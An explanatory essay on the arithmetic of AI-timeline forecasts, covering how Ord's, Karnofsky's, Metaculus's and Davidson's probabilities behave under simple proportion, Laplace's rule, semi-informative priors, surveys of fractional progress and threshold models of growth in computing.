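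In 2026, Toby Ord, who wrote the half-life paper, forecast when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. Scaling that 1 in 5 chance in proportion to time gives a median of 12.5 years, close to his 12, and a 12% chance within three years, close to his 10%. But it reaches 90% after 22.5 years, while Ord's forecast reaches 90% after 100.

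Up to 2038, the probability rises by an average of a little over 4 percentage points a year, almost exactly the pace that simple proportion assumes. The next 40 points take 88 years, at under half a point a year. A reader could not have inferred from "1 in 5 within five years" that the early pace would last until 2038, or that it would end then.

A constant hazard would put the median at 15.5 years and the 90% point at 51.6 years. Ord's median comes earlier, so his hazard must rise at some stage, and his 90% point comes later, so it must also fall at some stage. A reader can work this out from three numbers without knowing the shape of the curve.

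No single straight line fits the three probabilities Karnofsky gave in *AI Timelines* in 2021 for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. They were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If the first is treated as exactly 10%, simple proportion gives 26% by 2060, about half of Karnofsky's figure, and puts the median in 2096 instead of 2060. Starting from 50% by 2060 produces the opposite error, because simple proportion then reaches certainty by 2100, when Karnofsky still left about a one-in-three chance that transformative AI would not have arrived. The forecast implies an average rise of about 0.7 percentage points a year up to 2036, 1.7 from then until 2060, and 0.4 over the last forty years.

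The research group Epoch AI collected Karnofsky's forecast and many others in a review whose figures mostly date from 2022. Some of these forecasts are based on judgement, including one from Metaculus users, who in October 2022 collectively gave AGI a 29% chance by 2030. Counting from the end of 2022, simple proportion raises that chance to 50% in 2036 and 90% in 2047. The users' own forecast reached 50% at a similar date, 2039, but did not reach 90% until 2193. Simple proportion comes closer overall to the researcher Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast. From her 15% chance by 2030, it gives 50% in 2049, nine years later than her forecast, and 90% in 2070, seven years earlier.

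The review also covers formal models, and three of them give small chances by 2030. The biological anchors model estimates how much computing it would take to train AI as capable as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. The semi-informative priors model uses little more than how long people have tried to build AGI and how much they have put into it. The whole brain emulation model estimates when people could simulate a human brain in detail. That requires enough computing power, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience, so the date depends on whichever comes last. Such a simulation is only one possible route to transformative AI. The table scales each model's figure for 2030 from the end of 2022. Epoch AI filled in some of the models' figures by fitting a smooth curve to the rest.

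| Model | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Simple proportion, 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Simple proportion, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 28% | 78% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 4% | 88% | 10% |

Biological anchors and semi-informative priors differ by two percentage points in 2030 and by 58 in 2100. Of the three models, the one with the lowest probability in 2030 has the highest in 2100. Simple proportion gives exactly the biological anchors figure for 2100, 78%, but only by coincidence. It misses the 2050 figure by 19 points, and counting from 2020 instead of 2022 would give 64% for 2100.

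Even two probabilities do not necessarily fix the curve. To compare forecasts, Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to each one. For Karnofsky's forecast it used only his figures for 2060 and 2100, and the fitted curve gave a 24% chance by 2030. Karnofsky himself gave "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, six years later. The two are not strictly contradictory, but few people would say "more than 10%" if they meant well over 24%.

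The hazard bound explains what went wrong. Karnofsky's figures imply an average hazard of 1.8% a year up to 2060 and 1.0% a year from then until 2100. A gamma distribution's hazard cannot rise and then fall, so any gamma curve through those two points must have a hazard that falls from the start. Its average hazard up to 2036 is therefore at least 1.8% a year, which makes the chance by 2036 at least 23%. No gamma curve could match the 2060 and 2100 figures and also give a chance near 10% by 2036. Epoch AI warned that its curve would miss important aspects of Karnofsky's beliefs. Like the two premises of simple proportion, the choice of formula supplied the part of the forecast that the forecaster had not stated.

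### When simple proportion is close enough

If the hazard is constant, simple proportion is a good approximation while the total probability is small. It overshoots because it adds the full annual chance for every year, even though AGI may already have arrived in an earlier one. A 1% chance in one year becomes 3% in three years by simple proportion and 2.97% with a constant hazard, so someone planning a three-year research grant can use either figure. The overshoot is less than half a percentage point as long as the scaled-up figure stays below 10%. It is 4 points when 20% in five years is scaled up to 40% in ten, and 33 points when it is scaled up to 100% in 25.

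Simple proportion works only when the scaled-up probability is small too. The brain emulation model began with a probability of 1% by 2030, about as small as published figures get, and simple proportion was still wrong by 78 percentage points for 2100.

Simple proportion depends even more on a constant hazard than on small probabilities. If the hazard grows in proportion to time, doubling a short period roughly quadruples the probability, so 2% in two years becomes almost 8% in four, while simple proportion gives 4%. Scaling down is no more reliable. A 20% probability over five years gives 4% for the coming year by simple proportion and 4.4% with a constant hazard, but only 0.9% if the hazard grows from zero in proportion to time. The hazard usually changes less over a short period, so simple proportion works best for extending a small probability from one year to two or three, when the forecaster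 has no particular reason to expect a breakthrough or a halt in that time.

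## What decades without AGI imply about the years ahead

A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance within five years needs evidence for that figure and for the rest of the curve. One piece of evidence is that researchers have been trying to build AGI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the usual starting date for the field of AI, and have not succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that turns a record like this into a probability of success within any number of future years.

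### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace illustrated his rule of succession with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Applying the rule to AGI means treating each year of research as a trial that can succeed or fail. The rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before the first year every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

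For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

The chance of n + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m years fail too, once n years have failed. That is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of success within the next m years is

m/(n + m + 1).

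Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), applied the rule to the 64 years from 1957 to 2020. This gave a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to the end of 2036. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

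At the end of 2026, n is 70. The rule then gives AGI a 6.6% chance by 2031, 12% by 2036, 25% by 2050 and 51% by 2100. A forecaster who says "20% by 2031" is giving about three times the rule's figure, so must be relying on more than the number of years without AGI.

The formula gives a probability of one half when m is n + 1, so the median wait is always about as long as the wait so far. From the end of 2026, the median wait is 71 years, which puts the median date in 2097, and the 90% point is 639 years away. Simple proportion would put both dates far too early. Scaling up the 16/81 from 2020 adds 1/81 every year and reaches certainty at the end of 2101, when the formula gives 55%.

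The hazard, or the chance of success in the next year alone, is 1/(n + 2). It falls from 1 in 2 in 1957 to 1 in 66 in 2021 and 1 in 72 in 2027. The true p is constant in this model, so the hazard falls only because the forecaster's estimate of p falls. If p were 10%, the chance of 70 straight failures would be less than one in a thousand. If p were 1%, it would be about even. Seventy failures therefore almost rule out 10% but are only weak evidence against 1%, and the estimate moves towards the lower values. The average of a 10% and a 1% forecaster had a falling hazard for the same reason. Laplace's rule averages over every constant chance at once, and after 19 failed years it gives the falling curve 20/(20 + t) from the previous section.

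### Where the rule starts too high

Davidson did this calculation mainly to show its flaw. With n at zero, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. These estimates are too high, because people knew before AI research began that ambitious projects seldom succeed in their first year. Because the rule starts so high, its estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

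The early figures also depend on how long each trial lasts. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gives 52%. Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to make the trials ever shorter, so that the chance of success in the next t years, after T years of failure, approaches t/(T + t). After 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI within the ten years to 2036 is 10/80, or 12.5%, compared with 12.3% using yearly trials. The length of a trial then hardly matters, but the larger problem remains, and they warn that their version also gives too high a chance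 when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

How much the starting point matters depends on how long the record is compared with what one expected beforehand. Davidson gives the example of someone who guesses that a month-old building will stand for about another month, ignoring that most buildings last much longer. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, he accepts the rule for questions such as how long Christianity will last, because its survival so far is the main reason to expect it to continue.

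### A lower starting point

Davidson's replacement keeps Laplace's yearly trials but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first one, which he calls the first-trial probability. If that chance is 1/N, the chance of success within m years after n failures becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice for N is 300, which gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, for 2021 to 2036. The probability is 8.9% if N is 100 and 1.5% if N is 1,000.

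Davidson set the first-trial probability, 1/N, by looking at the track record of comparable efforts. He thought the most relevant were ambitious but feasible technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he took a 25% chance of success within 100 years as a cautious estimate, which gives an N of 300. A more optimistic estimate, 50% within 50 years, gives an N of 50. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, but he doubted that proving a theorem was much like building AGI. Two other comparisons set upper limits. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggested a first-trial probability below 1/130. And if researchers were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020, a chance much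 above 1/100 for each would imply implausibly many successes per decade. Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

In the discussion under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a reader defended Laplace's rule. The reader pointed out that the Dartmouth participants were very optimistic, so a high starting probability might not have seemed absurd in 1956. The reader also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. People call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because 65 years of work have not produced it, so a starting probability lowered for that ambition already partly reflects the failures, and it would be a mistake to lower it for them again. Davidson answered that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 anyway, since it would automate nearly all labor. But he conceded that knowing about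 the failures might have made his range of starting probabilities too low. No calculation can settle whether it did, because anyone choosing a starting probability now already knows what happened after 1956.

The formula above also fixes how fast the estimate falls. Davidson controls this with a number of "virtual successes", imaginary trials added to the real ones. Laplace's rule behaves as if there had been one success and one failure before the real trials began. An N of 300 with one virtual success behaves as if there had been one success and 299 failures. In general, after n real failures and with v virtual successes, the chance for the next year is

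1/(N + n/v).

Suppose the chance starts at 1/100. After 50 failures, it falls to 1/150 if v is 1, 1/600 if v is 0.1, and 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thought 50 failures should lower a forecaster's estimate by less than a v of 0.1 implies but more than a v of 10 implies, and he preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

The starting year matters less than one might expect. With N at 100, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.22%. But that calculation counts a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress or economic growth, the seven millennia before 1956 equaled 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance was between 4% and 5%.

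This formula shows how much the decades of failure should change a forecaster's estimate. For each starting point, the table compares the chance of AGI in the first 16 years of research with the chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failures.

| First-trial probability | First 16 years, seen from 1956 | 2021–2036, seen from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
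| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Decades of failure to build AGI greatly reduce high expectations of it but barely change low ones. That failure is therefore a good reason to distrust someone who has expected AGI every year since 1956, but a poor reason to put the chance near 1%. Anyone who puts it that low must have thought, before the research began, that AGI would take centuries.

### Counting effort instead of years

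A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore considered two other kinds of trial, one of which is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He used percentages because his estimates of how much work AGI would take ranged over several orders of magnitude, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 should count as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

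To set the chance per trial, he assumed that a typical field grows 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research had been growing at about 11%, so each calendar year contained about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. By 2020 researchers had completed the equivalent of about 160 typical years, and they would complete another 40 by 2036. With N at 300, the formula gives 40/499, or 8%, about twice the calendar-year figure.

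The other kind of trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop any single AI system. That maximum had grown even faster, and Davidson considered scenarios in which the largest training run by 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. With these trials, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 15%.

To combine the three versions, he gave each a starting weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which AGI should probably have arrived by 2020, which produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Pessimistic inputs, with a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and no computing trials, gave 1%. Optimistic inputs, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, fast growth and mostly late starting dates, gave 18%. The central estimate for 2100 was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

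Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) adds a figure for 2050, so the central forecast can be compared with simple proportion and Laplace's rule, with all three counted from the end of 2020.

| By | Davidson's central forecast | Simple proportion from his 2036 figure | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 8% | 20% |
| 2050 | 11% | 15% | 32% |
| 2100 | 20% | 40% | 55% |

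Simple proportion would give a probability of AGI by 2100 twice as high as Davidson's, put the median date in 2120 and make AGI certain by 2220. Davidson's forecast gives no date by which AGI is certain. His probability rises by half a percentage point a year up to 2036 and by less than a fifth of a point a year after that. It slows partly because failures to develop AGI accumulate and partly because he assumes that growth in the number of researchers and in spending on computing would slow after 2036.

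Davidson himself rejected equal yearly shares, because they make sense only if there is a date by which AGI will almost certainly exist.

### When failure suggests that AGI is impossible

Laplace's rule implies that AGI will eventually arrive with probability 100%, because however many years have passed without it, the chance that the next m years also pass without it shrinks towards zero as m grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant, proposed by the biologist Haldane, that leaves some probability for a trend that never breaks. For AGI, that would mean research never produces it.

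Davidson allowed for this by giving "AGI is impossible" a probability of its own. (This is narrower than "never", which also covers bans and catastrophes.) In the online discussion, he described what happens if a forecaster in 1956 gives impossibility 20% and Laplace's rule the other 80%. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures in a row are certain. Under Laplace's rule their chance is 1/65. The updated probability that AGI is impossible is therefore

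0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/65) = 94%.

That leaves about 6% for Laplace's rule, which gives a 20% chance by 2036, so the overall chance is 1.1%. Davidson's reply gave 92% and 1.6%, where this calculation gives about 94% and 1.1%. The formula used here reproduces the figures in his full report for other starting points, so the reply probably contains a small error. This does not affect his point that optimism about the early years can produce extreme pessimism later.

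| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | Belief that AGI is impossible, 2020 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 1.1% |

Every row starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible. Going down the table, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises and then falls. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easy if it was possible at all has to conclude from its absence that it probably isn't possible, while someone who expected it to take 300 years has learned almost nothing about whether it is. Davidson took the large jumps in the lower rows as a further reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. The length of the wait alone is also not enough to estimate the chance that AGI ever arrives, because the same 64 years raise a 20% doubt to 21% or to 94%, depending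 on how soon AGI should have come if it was possible.

### Whether one year is as good as another

This reasoning gives AGI the same chance of arriving in 1957 as in 2027, which ignores that inventions have prerequisites. A crew digging a tunnel through a mountain of unknown width has no chance of breaking through in the first week. A year of digging without a breakthrough doesn't show that the mountain is endless, and the crew may be nearly through. If AGI needs computers millions of times faster than those of 1957, the failures of the 1960s are no evidence of how hard it will be to build once such computers exist, and the chance of building it in a given year may have been rising all along.

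A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that AGI presumably becomes more likely over time because technology improves. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* goes further, denying that there is any clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success could bear on all later ones, and calling the resulting forecast useless.

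The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. Under Laplace's rule, counting years without AGI from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 from 12% to 27%. The start date matters less when the first-trial probability is lower, because the early failures then have little effect on the estimate.

Counting effort instead of years only partly addresses the objection. If the number of researchers grows by a steady percentage, each year contains the same number of 1% increases, so 1960 still counts as much as 2020. Trials based on computing do better because computing grew faster in the later years. One of Davidson's versions also ignores everything before AI training used roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. It gives the early decades no chance of producing AGI, so their failure to do so doesn't change its estimate. Its estimated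 probability of AGI by 2036 was between 13% and 22%, depending on spending.

Davidson also modeled the prerequisites directly. In one variant, AGI requires several achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. In another, the achievements must come in a fixed order. Both variants make AGI very unlikely at first and more likely after some decades. He set them to give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years as his simple model. By about year 50, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the simple model, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% in that model to 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

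This agreement depends on knowing nothing about how many achievements are still missing. If a forecaster knows that two remain, that they are independent, and that 64 years of effort have failed to produce either, Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036 and both together only 4%. With three remaining, the chance of achieving them all is 0.8%. Someone who thinks the last prerequisite has just been met should give a probability well above the simple model's. The objection therefore matters most when people have information about how far AI has come, and they have a great deal of it.

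Davidson's main defense is that he left this information out on purpose. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. The answer is a starting point that a forecaster then adjusts for all other evidence. In 2021 he expected one adjustment to lower the probability for the next few years, because AI was still far from human performance at tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research. Someone who starts from his figures today has to adjust for what AI has learned to do since. The method is weak as a forecast on its own, but it is useful for checking whether a forecaster's other evidence is strong enough to justify how far their forecast is from a figure like 8%.

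### After 2021

Davidson calculated in advance that if there was no AGI by the end of 2025, his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Such a drop can happen with little added pessimism. In the calendar-year version with N = 300, the chance falls from 4.2% to 2.9% almost entirely because 11 years remain instead of 16.

The 4.6% still uses the growth in researchers and computing that he projected in 2021, and nobody seems to have published the calculation with newer inputs. Faster growth would mean more failed trials so far, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036, but also more trials still to come, which raises it. The second effect is much larger when the first-trial probability is low. In the researcher version, each calendar year counts as two and a half typical ones. If that pace had continued, the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 would be 5.0%. If the pace had been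 twice as fast from 2021 onwards, the chance would be 9.3%, even after counting the extra failures. The doubling is an assumption, so these figures show only the direction and rough size of the effect.

Some evidence suggests that computing, at least, grew faster than forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Davidson and Ajeya Cotra had both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Crox apparently reviewed a later model of Davidson's, not the one from 2021. The later model doesn't treat the arrival of AGI as a lottery. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it estimates how much computing AGI would need and how much AI will speed up its own development by automating research.

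## Dates worked out from measured progress

Davidson's starting point deliberately leaves out how far AI has come. Many forecasters instead measure recent progress, estimate how much remains, and calculate when AI will complete it.

### A share of the distance

*A Definition of AGI* scores AI models on a scale where 100% means matching a well-educated adult, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. The score measures progress, so it doesn't mean that AGI is 57% likely. A marathon runner who has covered 24 of the 42 kilometers is also 57% of the way, but her chance of finishing may be 98%, or 5% if she has just torn a muscle. The score also lacks the deadline year that a cumulative probability always has.

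A share of the distance becomes a date only when somebody adds a speed. If a field has covered a share s of the distance in n years and keeps the same average speed, the remaining time is

n × (1 − s)/s.

Working out a date from measured progress resembles simple proportion, except that it scales up progress instead of probability. It is the more sensible method, since anyone who knew how much progress remained and how fast it was being made could calculate a date. But nobody knows how much progress remains before AGI, and the rate keeps changing.

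The economist Robin Hanson tried the method in 2012, in *AI Progress Estimate*. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and at a conference on probability in AI he compared the field with what he remembered. He guessed that it had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years in total, of which 180 to 380 remained. Hanson concluded more cautiously that there was "at least a century to go".

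He kept asking experts until 2017, always about their field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that areas which had since done well would not dominate the sample. The answers varied widely. Wendy Hall said that computer-assisted training had moved less than 1% of the way to human-level ability, which at that rate implies at least another 1,980 years. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level two decades earlier. In 2013, Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20% of the way, which implies 80 more years and human-level ability in 2093. But in October 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reported that language models broadly matched or exceeded most well-educated people at reading and writing, so the date implied by Cardie's estimate was decades too late.

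AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) repeated Hanson's calculation in 2020 on a larger survey from 2016. That survey had asked machine-learning researchers how far their subfield had come since they joined it. The table gives the median wait, counted from 2020.

| Respondents | Median wait | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample, about 15 experts | 372 years | 2392 |
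| 2016 survey, all respondents | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 24 years | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 142 years | 2162 |

Experience accounts for much of the gap between 372 and 36, because Hanson asked only people with 20 years in their field. Only eight people in the 2016 survey had that much experience, so the 142 is a rough figure.

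Acceleration would produce this pattern even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in 15 years and another 15% in the next five. A researcher who was there for all 20 years has seen 20% covered and expects the rest to take another 80 years. A colleague who joined for the last five has seen progress of 3% a year and expects it to take about 27. If the acceleration continues, both estimates are too late. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was speeding up. AI Impacts also considers it possible that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

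The survey also asked respondents directly when human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was again 2056. This match is weaker support than it looks, because the same people answered both questions and other wordings gave less consistent dates. The two medians also mean different things. Each person answered the direct question with the year of an even chance, while the calculation took the middle of a set of dates, one per person, with no probabilities attached. That middle date would be the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing only if the spread of opinion among researchers equaled the uncertainty that a single forecaster should have.

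AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The date is later if AGI needs nearly every subfield, and could be earlier if a few are enough.

### What 372 more years would require

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, replied to Hanson's estimate with an example about savings. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes 217 years to become $1 billion, and only 24 more to become $10 billion. A saver who wants $10 billion and measures progress in dollars is 10% of the way there after 217 years, and the formula above gives a remaining wait of nearly 2,000 years. If she counts factors of ten instead, she has completed nine out of ten, and the formula gives the correct 24 years.

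Computing power for AI has grown like the savings. It rose roughly a thousandfold over the 20 years that Hanson's first respondents looked back on. Progress at "the same speed for another 372 years" therefore includes 372 more years of growth in computing. Xu and Shulman assumed that spending on the largest training run grows with the world economy, at 3.5% a year, which multiplies spending by about 10^5 over that period. They also assumed that computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, which adds a factor of 10^48. Together, these assumptions give the largest run 10^53 times as much computing as at the start.

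GPT-3, the large language model they took as the state of the art, used about 10^23 operations in training. Human-level AI would then need 10^76 operations, vastly more than they estimated evolution had used to produce animal and human brains. Since evolution produced human intelligence with far less computing, they rejected the figure of 372 years. In their view, experts' sense of progress depends mostly on the last few factors of ten. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's time had passed, but few researchers would say a chimpanzee-level AI was 99% of the way to human level.

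The argument depends on computing being the main obstacle. If researchers have no idea what program to run, unlimited computing does not help them, and centuries of work could still be necessary. The argument is strongest against the figure from Hanson's small sample. The 142-year figure implies about 10^43 operations, which Xu and Shulman considered extremely high but more arguable.

Extending past speed can also give too early a date, because growth in computing and other inputs may slow before AI gets there. Some of the speed that researchers remember came from growth that has to end. Computing cannot grow by a factor of 10^53, and Xu and Shulman acknowledged that the extrapolation runs past physical limits. A straight line still gives too late a date if the last stretch goes quickly.

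### A line through two AGI scores

The same calculation can be done with the AGI score over a shorter period. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. That is 30 points in 29 months, and at this pace a model would reach 100% around January 2029. As of August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two scores. Any two points lie on a line, so these scores can't show whether the pace is steady.

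The score is the sum of ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. One of them is long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from experience over weeks and months. Both models scored zero on it. All 30 points of progress therefore came from the other nine abilities, which were left 33 points short of their combined maximum of 90. At the same pace, they would reach that maximum in spring 2028, and the total would stay at 90 until memory improved. The straight line reaches 100% only by assuming that memory starts to improve in time, and neither score provides any evidence of that. The line could also give too late a date, since a single advance in memory might add ten points in one release.

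The other abilities also improve at different rates. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models rose from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. A line through those scores reaches the human average in June 2026. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of late 2025 did only slightly better than chance, so there was hardly any trend to extend.

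Khoja and Hiscott handled this by asking what kind of advance each gap needs. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of them, including weaknesses in vision and hearing and the habit of making things up. Memory needed a breakthrough, in their view, though probably one no bigger than the first reasoning models of 2024. Adam Khoja, who is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, then gave a forecast with probabilities: a 50% chance that a company releases a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. No model can score above 95% without earning at least half of the memory points, so the forecast includes a judgement about the breakthrough. (Whether such a score would amount to AGI is a separate matter, for a later section.)

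The straight line reaches 95% in August 2028, a few months before Khoja's median. Khoja also gives a one-in-five chance that the score will still be out of reach at the end of 2030. Scaling up the 50% in proportion to time gives an 81% chance of reaching it by then, which happens to fit his forecast. The same scaling would make a score above 95% certain by March 2032, but Khoja gave no figure for that year.

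### Uncertain requirements

A forecaster who doesn't know how far away AGI is can put probabilities on the distance and let the dates follow from them. This is a threshold model. It has two parts: an uncertain requirement, such as the amount of computing that AGI needs, and a projection of how fast the inputs will grow. Let R be the gap between today's inputs and the requirement, in factors of ten, and let C(t) be the growth in inputs after t years, in the same units. AGI arrives when C(t) reaches R, so

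F(t) = P(R ≤ C(t)).

Suppose the gap is equally likely to be two, four or eight orders of magnitude. The second column of the table assumes that inputs grow at a constant half an order of magnitude per year. The third column assumes the same growth until the end of year 5, then a tenth of an order of magnitude per year.

| Gap, in factors of ten | Arrival with steady growth | Arrival if growth slows after year 5 |
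|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 4 | year 4 |
| 4 | year 8 | year 20 |
| 8 | year 16 | year 60 |

Progress in the first five years is two and a half factors of ten in both cases. If the gap is four factors of ten, the remaining one and a half take three more years at the old pace and 15 at the new one. The chance of arrival by year 4 is one in three in both columns, but the median arrival date moves from year 8 at the old pace to year 20 at the new one. In the slow case, there is no chance of arrival after year 4 and before year 20.

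If the gap is instead equally likely to be any size from zero to eight factors of ten, steady growth adds 6.25 percentage points to the probability each year until arrival is certain in year 16. This is simple proportion, so the rule is correct for anyone who believes both that the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range of factors of ten and that inputs will grow at a constant rate until they have covered that range. With the slowdown, the probability reaches 31% in year 5 and then rises by only 1.25 points a year. It is 45% in year 16 and reaches 100% in year 60.

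The hazard here falls after year 5 because of the inputs, so the forecaster could have announced the whole curve on the first day. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, it falls because the forecaster learns from failure that AGI is hard.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, now mostly of historical interest, was a threshold model of this kind. More recent forecasters have changed the assumed growth path more than the basic idea.

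### Soon or much later

The slow column illustrates the argument for expecting AGI either soon or much later. Companies have quickly increased the computing used for training by devoting a growing share of money, chips and electricity to it, and none of these shares can grow forever. If AGI doesn't arrive while computing is growing this quickly, it may take much longer.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* in June 2025, when some of his guests expected AGI in two years and others in 20. According to Web Directions' summary of the essay, which has the same title, he thought AGI was fairly likely this decade, but that the yearly chance would drop sharply if it had not come by then. He expected growth in computing to reach its limits around 2030, leaving better algorithms as the main source of progress. Another summary, *why i dont think agi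 is right around the corner*, lists two of his even bets: 2028 for AI that does a business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager, and 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human office worker.

Scott Alexander, in his forecast at Astral Codex Ten, gives a world shortage of computing power from about 2028 as one of several arguments for later dates. Unlike Patel, he treats it as a possibility to weigh, because nobody knows how heavily better algorithms depend on having more computers to test them on.

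The length of the delay depends on how sharply growth slows. If growth in the example only halves after year 5, to a quarter of a factor a year, the dates are years 4, 11 and 27 instead of 4, 20 and 60.

A more basic objection is that AI itself may become an input. If AI systems do the research, algorithms could improve fast enough to make up for slower growth in computing, and the hazard might not fall at all. Patel changed his mind in this direction. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* reports that in an essay of 13 November 2026, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his prediction that in 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Noahpinion's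 *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics. Both fields reward persistence and have many fairly easy results still to be found, and in mathematics AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years.

The same article also gives the case against a self-sustaining speed-up. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI research has diminishing returns. Each gain in ability brings a smaller gain in speed, and further acceleration needs exponentially more computing and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has become more expensive. If they are right, automated research delays the slowdown but does not prevent it, and a forecaster should keep a substantial probability on late dates.

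### METR's time horizon

Threshold models need a measure of ability that stays usable for years. Ordinary tests don't provide one, because AI models master each test soon after it appears and scores on a harder one are not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR, the organization whose task data Ord analyzed, got around this by using human time as a common scale of difficulty. METR timed human experts on tasks from several tests, the shortest taking about a second and the longest many hours. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

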